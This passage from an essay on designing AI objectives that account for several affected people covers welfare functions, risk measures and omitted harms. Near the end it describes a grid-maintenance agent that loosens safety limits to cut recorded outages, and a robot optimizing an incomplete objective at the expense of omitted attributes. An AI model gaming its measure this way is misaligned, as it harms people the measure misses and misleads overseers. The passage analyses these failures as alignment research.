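Later work has compared these methods with newer ones, but often on different measures. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that cause harm only in combination, such as several robots blocking a corridor with large shelves. One baseline, a modified considerate reward, led two real robots into harmful states 46.83 per cent of the time, compared with 40.33 per cent for robots that ignored side effects and 10.33 per cent for the new method.

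This is weak evidence against *Be Considerate*. The two higher figures have standard deviations of about 5 points, so the difference between them may be noise. The modified reward also replaces other people's future returns with the part of a joint penalty that the method attributes to the other robots. The experiment measures how often robots enter harmful states, not how well anyone else does afterwards.

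*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measures whether an agent rescues a trapped person. Its gridworld is based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The task rewards the agent only for reaching a goal, and the agent can get trapped in a vat itself. The agent learns to estimate how much reward it could earn from each state under many random reward functions, and uses these estimates to value both its own position and the trapped person's. The researchers add a bonus for improving the person's position and a penalty for damaging the surroundings.

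In all four layouts with a trapped person, this agent rescued them in at least 99.5 per cent of the final training episodes. With the damage penalty alone, the rate was at most 0.3 per cent, so an agent that only avoids side effects will usually leave the person in the vat. The empathic method of Bussmann and colleagues did well when the vat was near the shortest path but poorly when a rescue required a detour. Tong and colleagues did not test *Be Considerate* and argue only that their own method applies more widely because it doesn't need other people's rewards. Their method still assumes that being trapped is as bad for the person as for the agent, which is true by design in this test environment.

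Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, test language models instead of gridworld agents. They measure how often a model's behavior looks like concern for another AI model rather than a person. In one of seven settings, a model has filled a shared computing queue, and another can't run its jobs unless the first gives up some of its places. Averaged over all settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 behaved this way 38 per cent of the time, and four models from other companies did so 27 to 32 per cent of the time. The study comes from Anthropic and its fellows program.

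When Claude monitored conversations between agents, it always stepped in to stop abuse if this left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose. An agent with a fixed caring coefficient would respond to this tradeoff too. But Claude's behavior also depended on how the other model was labelled. In a resource-sharing test, it gave resources 51 per cent of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15 per cent of the time to Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Cassel and colleagues caution that they lack strong evidence that concern for the other model's welfare causes any of this behavior, which could also come from a habit of being helpful or from imitating human manners.

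## What the designer must specify about each person

The considerate agents in the kitchen tests knew what the next cook wanted and could do because the researchers had told them. The designer of an agent for a real kitchen, road or clinic has to find this out and turn it into numbers. That means settling:

- who is on the list, and whether each entry is a person or a group
- which signal stands for each party's outcome
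- the units and zero point of that signal
- the weight of each party
- the period over which the agent adds up outcomes
- how the parties' outcomes vary together

Listing groups instead of people affects how much weight each person gets. In Kim and colleagues' example of a health program, one reward function might favor older people and another might favor people with low incomes, so someone who is both old and poor counts twice. A group's average can also hide harm to one person. If a robot's designer lists 100 pedestrians as one party and records their average return, a fall that lowers one pedestrian's return by 3 points lowers the party's return by only 0.03.

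The period over which outcomes are measured can change who is worst off. Suppose Ann's outcomes are 2 in January and 8 in February, and Ben's are 5 in both months. They do equally well over the two months, but an agent that judges each month separately will favor Ann in January and Ben in February.

Health economists have long had to choose a signal. They often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a healthy year. The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes several ways to find that fraction in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). Researchers can ask people to rate a health state on a visual scale, or ask how many healthy years they would accept in place of a longer time in that state. They can also use the standard gamble, which asks people to compare living in that state for certain with a gamble between full health and death,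 and to say what chance of full health would make the two equally good. Other researchers measure well-being more broadly, by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives or how they feel from moment to moment. These methods can give different numbers for the same person.

### Separate records and joint records

The designer needs only each party's own distribution of returns for an ex ante objective, and only each party's average return for the welfare of expected returns. Economists often assume that individuals also judge prospects by their own outcomes alone. *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi, 2020), for example, uses a model in which people care only about the probabilities of their own consumption levels.

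An ex post objective generally needs the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each complete outcome vector. The expected sum is an exception, because summing and taking the expectation give the same result in either order. Knowing only that Ann and Ben each have an even chance of a dose doesn't determine the expected minimum. It equals the probability that both get one, which could be anything from 0, as under Lottery, to 0.5, as under Shared fate.

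The joint distribution also takes far more numbers to specify. If each of ten patients either gets a dose or doesn't, ten probabilities describe their separate prospects, but the joint distribution needs 1,023. An agent that trains in a simulator doesn't have to estimate them. It sees the whole outcome vector at the end of each episode, so it can apply the welfare function to each vector and average the results.

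The problem is harder when the data come from separate records. If one clinic reports how often Ann gets her medicine and another reports the same for Ben, the designer has to guess how often both go without on the same day. If the designer assumes independence, the expected minimum is 0.25. An agent using this figure would rather give each patient 0.3 of a dose for certain, which is a mistake if the policy is really Shared fate. Two designers with the same data and the same welfare function can choose different policies if they make different assumptions about how the outcomes are related.

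### Units and zero points

Suppose the true outcomes for two people are (4, 6) under policy P and (5, 5) under policy Q. The table shows what happens if the agent misreads the first person's outcomes.

| First person's readings | P | Q | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (4, 6) | (5, 5) | tie at 10 | Q, by 5 to 4 | Q, by 25 to 24 |
| Doubled | (8, 6) | (10, 5) | Q, by 15 to 14 | P, by 6 to 5 | Q, by 50 to 48 |
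| Raised by 10 | (14, 6) | (15, 5) | tie at 20 | P, by 6 to 5 | P, by 84 to 75 |

Doubling the first person's readings makes them look better off than the second under both policies, so the minimum wrongly selects P. The product still selects Q because the error doubles the product for both policies. Adding 10 to the readings instead makes the product select the wrong policy too, because the product depends on proportional changes, and a rise from 4 to 5 is a gain of 25 per cent while a rise from 14 to 15 is a gain of only 7 per cent. A constant error does not affect the comparison between the policies' sums, but doubling does.

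Amartya Sen's work on social choice separates two properties of welfare numbers, measurability and comparability. Measurability concerns what one person's numbers mean. They may only rank outcomes from worse to better, or they may also give the relative size of gains, or ratios to a fixed zero. Comparability concerns which comparisons between people are meaningful. The minimum requires comparable levels, since applying it means identifying who is worse off, though not by how much. Squaring everyone's true outcomes therefore leaves its result unchanged. The sum requires comparable gains and losses, so squaring changes its result to P, by 52 to 50. The product requires a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit.

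A designer can also change the result by shifting everyone's zero point by the same amount. Many formulas require positive rewards, and adding a constant is an easy way to get them. The two delivery trips in the first section had outcomes of (9, 8, 3) with the collision and (7, 6, 6) without it. Nash welfare, computed as a product, ranks the trip without the collision higher, by 252 to 216. If the designer adds 10 to every entry, the trip with the collision ranks higher, by 4,446 to 4,352. Any constant above about 4.7 reverses the ranking. Larger constants make the product give less priority to the worst-off.

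Another common step is to rescale every party's rewards to run from 0 to 1. Mandal and Gan assume rewards in this range, and economists call it relative utilitarianism when utilities are rescaled this way and then added. But this rescaling treats one party's worst outcome as equal to another's. Suppose the customer's worst outcome is a cold meal and the pedestrian's is a broken hip. Both score 0. A route that is certain to deliver a cold meal and leave the pedestrian unharmed has a total of 1. A route that delivers a hot meal but has an even chance of breaking the pedestrian's hip has an expected total of 1.5, so the agent takes the second route.

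To make a better scale, someone must judge how one person's loss compares with another's. Harsanyi's impartial observer would do this by imagining each person's life. Mongin and Pivato object that the observer may have no access to some features of people's preferences, which leaves no basis for the comparison. The agent without allergies in the peanut example had the same difficulty.

Weights cannot replace this judgment, because they depend on the utility scales. According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi recognized in 1955 that each observer would use different scales and therefore different weights. He later proposed choosing the scales that make all the weights equal, but no assumption of his theorem justifies that choice.

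### Counting caution twice

The signal may already include a person's attitude to risk. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of an amount of money. An even chance of 0 or 100 then has an expected utility of 5, while 20 for certain has a utility of 4.47, so the person prefers the gamble. An agent that applies CVaR at level 0.5 to the same utilities gives the gamble a score of 0 and takes the 20. The agent goes against the person's preference at any level below about 0.9.

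This person would accept 25 for certain in place of the gamble, even though the gamble averages 50. A designer could reproduce that caution by applying CVaR at level 2/3 directly to the money, which also gives 25. But an agent that applies the same CVaR to the square roots counts the person's caution twice, and gets a utility of 2.5, equivalent to only 6.25 for certain.

CVaR can double-count a person's risk aversion, depending on what their utilities represent. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) distinguishes diminishing marginal utility from "pure" risk aversion. Someone may prefer £100 for certain to an even chance of £300 because the first £100 is worth more to them than the next £200. But a person can also value every pound equally and still dislike the risk of ending up with nothing. If the designer measured how much each amount benefits the person without using gambles,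 the utilities leave out pure risk aversion, and CVaR can add it. Utilities inferred from the person's choices between gambles already include both, so CVaR would count pure risk aversion twice.

The standard gamble mixes the two. Suppose a patient thinks a year in ill health is worth half a healthy year, and is as cautious as the person with the square-root utility. The patient will accept the gamble only if the chance of full health is at least √0.5, or about 0.71. The standard gamble therefore scores the state at 0.71 instead of 0.5, and a cure appears to add 0.29 instead of 0.5. A more cautious patient seems to gain less from being cured, so an agent that adds up gains would give that patient lower priority.

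The 2021 paper *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* proves that no criterion can be rational, respect individual preferences and also ignore people's risk attitudes when assessing situations without risk. A designer who wants a pure measure of health and also wants to respect patients' choices between gambles must therefore give up one of those aims or accept a criterion that isn't rational.

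### Users, designers and regulators

A designer who avoids double counting still has to decide whose caution the agent should apply. Thoma calls an artificial agent a moral proxy when it makes decisions on behalf of people. In Thoma's account, the agent might represent either the users and others who would previously have made each decision themselves, or the designers, companies and regulators who can control many such decisions at once.

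In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue center can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. All lives count equally, so diminishing utility can't explain a preference for the first accident. She thinks many people would still choose it, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral. An agent that represents individual rescue coordinators should then be able to make the same choice.

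The choice is different for someone who sets the rule for 100 such decisions. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always choosing the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that an agent that represents designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in each decision, because the overall result is almost certain to be better.

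This argument depends on how many decisions there are and how much better the risky option is. Thoma also considers a version where the chance of saving three people is only 34 per cent. Over 100 decisions, the risky rule then has about a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer people than the cautious one. Bringing that chance down to 1 per cent would take about 27,000 decisions. Thoma assumes that the decisions are independent, which is false if one fault affects them all, as a fault in the robot's camera would.

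According to Thoma, if agents follow their users' caution, more people may die overall, and it seems unfair to blame designers for those deaths. But if agents are risk-neutral, users may have to live with the results of choices they would have rejected. One argument for letting users choose is liberal neutrality, the idea that the state and large companies shouldn't impose one view where reasonable people disagree. Thoma suggests giving users this choice through adjustable risk settings.

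But the people at risk may be neither users nor designers. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing a person who is stumbling at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way, but an adjustable setting would let that passenger decide how much risk the three strangers face. Liberal neutrality, though a good reason to let people choose their own risks, is a much weaker reason to let them choose risks for others.

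### Deferring to the person at risk

The designer could instead have the agent follow the risk attitude of the person who bears the risk. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* discusses a patient who can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 18. With the risky treatment the patient would lose only 1.8 years on average, but a cautious patient might reasonably refuse it. Thoma sets out three views on how someone should choose for the patient: apply any reasonable risk attitude, apply one required attitude, or defer to the patient's own.

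The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks we should defer to a patient's attitude to risk when we know it. When we don't, she thinks we should apply the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, because someone could reasonably complain that we took too much risk on their behalf, but not that we were too careful. Thoma replies that this asymmetry needs a justification. A patient may also have grounds to complain of too much caution. If a safe option leaves someone in misery and a gamble offers the only chance of a decent life, refusing the gamble protects them from very little.

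Whether an agent should defer to a person's risk attitudes may depend on what kind of thing those attitudes are. If a patient values safety for its own sake, choosing the risky treatment takes away something the patient wanted, even if it turns out well. If caution is only the patient's way of pursuing a longer life, someone else can pursue the same goal differently. Thoma compares this second case to a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces. A friend who takes the other one has not wronged the shopper. Risk attitudes may matter more than the shopper's habit, perhaps because they are part of a person's character, but a cautious person might still be happy for a bolder agent to act on their behalf.

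Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's decisions for others had little relation to what they predicted those others would choose. People were sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes less. This suggests that few people follow a strict rule of deferring to what others would choose, but not that they are right to ignore it.

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) extends her view of risk to distribution. She considers what cautious people would choose if they didn't know who they would be, and derives a rule that gives more weight to the worse-off. The rule resembles the generalized Gini function. In a July 2026 talk, Buchak argued that taking a risk for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits among many. If she is right, a designer could choose the risk measure and the welfare function together.

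Critics doubt both the derivation and its results. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that the method, when extended to uncertain prospects, can recommend choices that everyone rationally opposes and choices certain to produce a worse distribution. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects Buchak's assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen raises objections to using extra caution as the default for people whose attitudes we don't know. That default matters most for future generations, because we can't ask them about their attitudes.

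### When people's attitudes differ

Deference becomes difficult when an agent affects people who disagree about risk. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl has argued that we must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less than another or one that is sure to turn out worse than another. The following constructed case shows how. The numbers are levels of well-being, and heads and tails are equally likely.

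| Option | Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Ben, heads | Ben, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Swapped | 10.1 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Ann is cautious and values her gamble under Swapped the same as a certain 3.05, so she prefers Matched, which gives her 4 either way. Ben is risk-neutral and expects 5 under Matched and 4.1 under Swapped, so he also prefers Matched. But on heads, Matched gives one person 10 and the other 4, while Swapped gives 10.1 and 4.1. On tails, Matched gives 4 and 0, while Swapped gives 4.1 and 0.1. An impartial planner must therefore think Swapped turns out better whichever way the coin lands.

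The gap between the two people is the same under both options, so this conflict doesn't depend on a dislike of inequality. It affects planners who add up well-being as well as those who favor the worst-off. A planner can avoid it by applying the same attitude to risk to everyone. A risk-neutral planner, for example, would say that Ann is mistaken about which prospect is better for her, or that her caution doesn't bind anyone else. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) proposes instead to take account of people's risk attitudes through the complaints they could make about a decision.

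The order of operations determines which side of the dilemma an agent takes. A risk-first objective can use a different risk measure for each person. With CVaR at level 0.5 for Ann and the mean for Ben, the sum is 9 for Matched and 4.2 for Swapped, so the agent chooses Matched, which they both prefer. A combine-first objective applies a single risk measure to the group's welfare, so it cannot reflect both Ann's caution and Ben's neutrality. With the sum as its welfare function, it chooses Swapped at every α. A designer who picks the combine-first order therefore also decides that the designer or society, rather than each affected person, will set the level of caution.

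Hayashi considers two plausible requirements for setting society's level of caution. If everyone prefers one prospect to another, society should too, and if everyone becomes more risk-averse, society should as well. He proves that when society also maximizes expected utility, it can meet both requirements only by always copying one person's preferences, as long as people's rankings of riskless outcomes stay the same.

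Individual risk aversion changes how society ranks outcomes that involve no risk. Suppose society adds up utilities and must choose between giving one person 9 and the other 1 for certain, and a coin toss that gives both people 4.2 or both 4.8. If people are risk-neutral, the certain outcome totals 10 and the toss averages 9, so society avoids the risk. If both people become more cautious and their utilities are square roots, the certain outcome totals 4 and the toss averages 4.24. Society now takes the gamble because it has become more averse to inequality. Hayashi suggests either accepting that risk attitudes affect how we judge riskless outcomes or giving up the idea that these attitudes are simply a matter of taste. A designer therefore can't rely on making each person's utility more cautious to make the agent more cautious overall.

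### Errors in estimated rewards

Most of the learning methods in the earlier sections, including those of Kim and colleagues (2025) and Siddique and colleagues (2026), start from rewards already specified. Kim and colleagues suggest using simulations to estimate how well a policy does under those rewards. Mandal and Gan also assume that the agent knows all parties' reward functions, although they show that their algorithm works when the agent has to learn them. Tests of such methods measure how well an agent pursues the rewards it is given, so they don't show how much harm it does if those rewards misrepresent people.

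Objectives that focus on the worst-off are especially sensitive to such errors. Suppose an agent knows that a familiar policy gives each of ten people exactly 4.5. A new policy would give each of them 5, but the agent's estimate for each person is independently either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The lowest estimate is 4 unless all ten are too high, which happens once in 1,024 cases. An agent that maximizes the minimum therefore almost always rejects the new policy, although it is better for everyone. An agent that maximizes the average chooses the new policy about 95 per cent of the time because the errors partly cancel out.

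If the agent compares thousands of equally good policies using estimates with errors of this kind, it will probably find one where all ten estimates are too high. It will then choose that policy and expect a minimum of 6, when the true minimum is 5. Comparing more policies makes such an overestimate more likely.

Errors that always go in the same direction can be worse than random ones. Suppose Ann's true outcome is 3 and Ben's is 4, but the agent estimates Ann's as 5 because she rarely complains. If the agent helps whoever is worst off, it will help Ben. More data of the same kind will only make the agent more certain of the wrong number. The product of everyone's outcomes is also sensitive to small errors near zero, where estimating 0.2 instead of 0.1 changes it as much as doubling another person's outcome would.

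Too few simulated episodes can also bias a comparison, even when every reward is correct. The minimum of expectations is 0.5 for both Lottery and Shared fate. If the agent estimates each patient's average from ten simulated days, one patient will usually do better by chance under Lottery, and the lower of the two averages has an expected value of about 0.38. Under Shared fate, the patients' averages are always equal, so the estimate has an expected value of 0.5. The agent will therefore tend to favor Shared fate, although its stated objective scores the two equally. This bias shrinks with more episodes, and with 100 simulated days the expected estimate for Lottery rises to 0.46.

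## Whether the omission problem is solved or moved

The errors described in the last section distort outcomes that the designer has tried to record. Other harms go unrecorded, as the injuries to the bus passengers in Tallinn probably would have. Giving each affected party a separate outcome brings some of these harms into the objective. But a short proof shows that any harm still missing has as little influence as it had with a single return.

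### Policies that the objective cannot tell apart

Let F be the joint distribution of the outcome vector (G₁, …, Gₙ) under some policy. A risk-first objective uses each party's own distribution, which we can read off F. A combine-first objective uses the distribution of W(G₁, …, Gₙ), which we can compute from F. In both cases the policy's score is

J = Φ(F),

where Φ is the rule that results from the designer's choice of risk measure, welfare function and order. If two policies have the same F, they have the same score. Changing α or the weights in the welfare function replaces one Φ with another, and the policies still tie. The method of Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler attaches weights to particular states, so its scores can depend on more than F. But it also has to rank two policies equally if they give every listed person the same outcome in every state.

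Suppose the robot can cross a road at two places. The operator, the customer and the pedestrians have the same distribution of outcomes at both, but at one of them buses have to brake hard. Any objective that depends only on those outcomes gives both crossings the same value. If the crossing where buses brake hard instead gets the meal to the customer a second sooner, an agent that maximizes the expected sum of those outcomes will use it no matter how many bus passengers fall.

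The proof covers only policies with the same F. An omitted harm can still influence the agent if it tends to occur together with something on the list, like a collision that also delays the meal. Adding a party to the list can give different Fs to two policies that used to have the same one, and it never does the reverse. A longer list therefore reduces the problem, but only for harms that change one of the new entries.

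### Four ways to omit a harm

An agent that plans ahead has to use the F that its model predicts, which may differ from the true F. That prediction can omit a harm in four ways.

*A person is missing from the list.* The passengers on the bus are an example.

*A listed person's signal misses the harm.* *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that is designed to yield to pedestrians but splashes them by driving through puddles without slowing down. The pedestrians are on the list, but their signal covers only collisions. Some harms are hard to put into any signal. For example, *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers of AI agents deal with risk, lists a loss of self-worth among workers who come to see an agent as better at their job.

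*The harm comes after the period the returns cover.* *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) mentions an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. If the episode ends before the vase lands, nobody's return includes the damage.

An agent's model may give a harmful event no probability. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues write that this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. A designer could list everyone in the home and record every injury, and still train the agent in a simulator where nobody sleeps on the floor.

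Risk aversion does not help with bad events to which the model assigns probability 0. CVaR at level α can weight an event by up to 1/α times its probability in the model, but if that probability is 0, the weight is still 0. Even a worst-case rule covers only events that are possible in the model.

Each omission needs a different repair. If the signal records only collisions, adding people to the list will not make it record other kinds of harm, and even a better signal will leave out harms that occur after the episode ends.

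### Moving a risk off the list

Risk aversion can also make an omission worse. In an example with made-up numbers, policy A gives the listed people, whom the agent treats as one party, a 1 per cent chance of losing 100. Under policy B, they lose 3 for certain, and an unlisted person has a 5 per cent chance of losing 100.

| Measure of loss | Policy A | Policy B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
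| Mean, listed people only | 1 | 3 | A |
| CVaR at 1 per cent, listed people only | 100 | 3 | B |
| Mean of the total, everyone | 1 | 8 | A |
| CVaR at 1 per cent of the total, everyone | 100 | 103 | A |

A risk-neutral agent that counts only the listed people picks A. If the same agent minimises CVaR at 1 per cent, it picks B, which raises the expected loss to everyone together from 1 to 8. Less extreme risk aversion also leads it to pick B. A's CVaR loss is 1/α when α is at least 1 per cent, so the agent prefers B at any α below one third.

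The agent will give up more than a risk-neutral agent would to protect the listed people from a rare loss. One way of protecting them endangers the unlisted person, though the agent has no reason to harm that person. The more risk-averse the agent is, the more of these trades it considers worthwhile.

Once the unlisted person is on the list, the total loss is lower under A at every α. An agent that looks only at the worst-off party can still miss the difference. If it computes CVaR at 1 per cent on the larger of the two parties' losses in each episode, both policies score 100, because CVaR at that level is the same for a 1 per cent chance and a 5 per cent chance of the same loss. At α = 5 per cent, A scores 20 and B scores 100, so the agent picks A.

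In other cases, risk aversion helps people who aren't on the list. A robot that slows down to avoid a rare collision with a listed pedestrian is also safer for an unlisted cyclist. The effect on unlisted people depends on whether the cautious option removes the danger or shifts it onto somebody else, and a designer can't tell which from the listed people's returns.

### Optimizing an incomplete objective

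So far the agent has chosen between two fixed policies. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when a robot keeps optimizing an incomplete objective for as long as it can. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and limited resources force tradeoffs between them. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes and increases whenever one of those included does.

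Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 5 of each, for a utility of 20, and its objective counts only revenue and engagement quality. When it maximizes that objective, these two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to 0. The system's score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the designer's utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

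Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the robot eventually brings the human's utility down to any given level. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true if each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or uses more resources. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

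The attributes could be different people's outcomes, although the model has only one human. The robot then serves the people listed in its objective by taking from everybody else. A sum or a generalized Gini function over the listed people satisfies the theorems' assumptions, but the minimum does not, because it can stay the same when one listed person gains. The reasoning about the final state still applies to the minimum, since the robot can raise the lowest outcome by spreading the freed resources over all the listed people.

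Nothing in the model is random, so each policy has only one possible result. Measures such as CVaR don't change the value of a guaranteed result, which means a risk-averse robot would do exactly what a risk-neutral one does. Risk aversion therefore doesn't protect against this kind of harm.

The result's reach is also limited by its assumptions that the objective never changes, the robot never stops short of the optimum, and all the attributes compete for the same resources. A delivery robot in one town has little power to take resources from the people its objective leaves out, and some improvements, such as quieter motors, help them as well as the people it includes. The theorems are a better guide to a powerful agent with broad control over resources.

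### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about very capable agents by asking how much information a safe objective has to contain. They study objectives that score only outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that a useless, untrained agent would meet. Under their assumptions, an objective that avoids catastrophe must contain at least

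(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here v is the safety threshold. The number q reflects how well things go if a capable agent optimizes an arbitrary objective, and Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. A small p makes the requirement larger because the designer can't know which safe outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify many of them.

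They estimate that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The formula alone doesn't imply numbers this large. With v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = 0.000001, it gives about 2.3 million bits, which is less data than a typical digital photograph. The formula counts only the information needed to narrow the possibilities down to safe ones, so the terabyte figure applies only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

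The proof also assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by dividing outcomes into groups, so that what the agent learns about one outcome applies to its whole group but to no other. They argue that the requirement probably stays very large even then. Someone who wants to list people instead of harms should question this assumption first, because a person's values carry over from one situation to another. For example, a pedestrian who doesn't want to be knocked down on a footpath doesn't want it at a bus stop either.

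### The case for progress

People may be easier to list than harms. If an agent can affect 20 groups of people, each in 50 harmful ways, a designer who penalizes every combination has to think of and write 1,000 penalties. Finding one good signal for each group would require only 20 signals. Broad descriptions such as "anyone on the pavement" can also cover people the designer has never thought about individually.

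A designer who penalizes specific accidents, such as breaking a vase or getting a pedestrian wet, has to write another penalty for every new kind of accident. In the tests in *Be Considerate* that involve a key, the agent put the key back before leaving because this raised the next agent's return, although nobody had written a penalty for taking it. This approach saves the designer work only if its signals reflect what people value and not just a few events.

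Unlike vases, people can also report what a signal has missed. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road and stayed there because the birds did not move. The cars later received the missing information that they could edge forward to startle the birds. A list also helps people outside the company, because they can read it and object if they are not on it. Omissions from a single reward are much harder to notice.

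### The case that the problem has only moved

The list still depends on the designer's foresight. A delivery robot covers a limited area, so a careful designer can find most of the people it affects. Finding them is much harder when an agent chooses its own plans. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might undercut small sellers, mislead buyers or press a supplier to work faster, and each of these plans affects different people. The agent needs the list to choose a plan, so the designer has to write it before knowing which plan the agent will choose and whom that plan will affect.

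Listing everyone an agent might affect doesn't settle whose preferences take priority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), which criticizes Kolt's approach, warns that unless something settles this, attempts to serve many competing interests can end in paralysis. A welfare function sets the priorities, so the agent need not stall. But the designer chooses the function, and the people it disadvantages may not accept that choice.

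A complete list of the people affected can also rely on poor measures of their outcomes. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Giving every customer a separate entry would not help if each entry only counted that customer's outages. A designer who noticed this problem could correct the measure. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix any single failure, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to find in advance.

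The two arguments are compatible. If a listed person's signal is good, the designer no longer has to foresee every way the agent could harm that person, but still has to foresee who will be affected, when the harm will appear and what can happen in the environment. How much this helps depends on the agent. It helps most when the agent has a narrow task and a known neighborhood.

### Uncertainty about what people value

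One way to rely less on foresight is to let the agent be unsure about what matters. *Be Considerate* represents this uncertainty with a set of possible value functions and their probabilities. The agent need not know how many other people exist or which value function belongs to whom, so the method can protect people nobody has named. But someone has to supply the functions and probabilities. If none of the functions resembles the values of a standing bus passenger, the method gives those values no probability and the passenger is left out again.

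Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the idea to the designer's own intentions. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target and keep off the grass. She tests it in a world of grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. Their robot treats the reward she wrote as evidence of what she wants, in light of the world she wrote it for. It assigns each candidate set of weights w a probability proportional to

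P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the probability before the robot sees the written reward, φ lists how much of each terrain the robot would cross on average in the test world if it followed that reward, and β reflects how good the engineer is at writing rewards. Z(w) stops a candidate from gaining merely because it gives high scores to everything. There is no lava in the test world, so the written reward provides no evidence about the weight on lava, and the robot remains as unsure about it as it was at the start.

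Risk aversion can then change the robot's choice. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to weights of +10 and −10 on lava, and going around the lava loses 2 points. The average weight is 0, so a risk-neutral robot drives through. A robot that maximizes the worst case compares −10 with −2 and goes around. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several other ways to be cautious, including comparing each state with a familiar reference point.

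This is the only remedy discussed here that uses risk aversion to avoid a harm nobody foresaw. It works because the agent is averse to uncertainty about its objective, whereas CVaR of a fixed return covers only bad luck. It still assumes that the robot knows the world the designer had in mind, that the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward, and that the robot's sensors register the unfamiliar thing. In some tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot no ready-made indicator for lava, and it still avoided lava by reasoning from raw observations. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the method does not scale to large, complex settings. And because the method infers what the designer wants, even a perfect inference leaves out bus passengers if the designer doesn't care about them.

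Planning for the worst case is also difficult because a narrow set of possible values may omit somebody, while a very wide set will include someone who objects strongly to anything the agent might do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a related result about a human who knows only that a robot will improve its stated objective. In the worst case, the robot gains almost nothing on that objective while doing enormous damage to something else, so the human's best guarantee is the zero gain from switching the robot off at once.

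### Penalties for side effects in general

Another approach is to penalize the agent for changing the world, whoever the change affects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

R = (specified reward) − λ × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state),

where the baseline is usually the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The designer doesn't need a list of people or harms, but has to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and λ.

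Krakovna and colleagues give the agent extra reward for still being able to reach many possible goals from the state it leaves behind. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal three steps away is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a goal that has become impossible is worth nothing. If the agent breaks a vase, it loses the value of every goal that requires the vase, although nobody told it that vases matter.

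On its own, this reward can lead the agent to interfere with people. If a person is about to eat some food, every goal that involves the food will soon be out of reach, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by counting only goals that would also have been reachable if the agent had followed the baseline.

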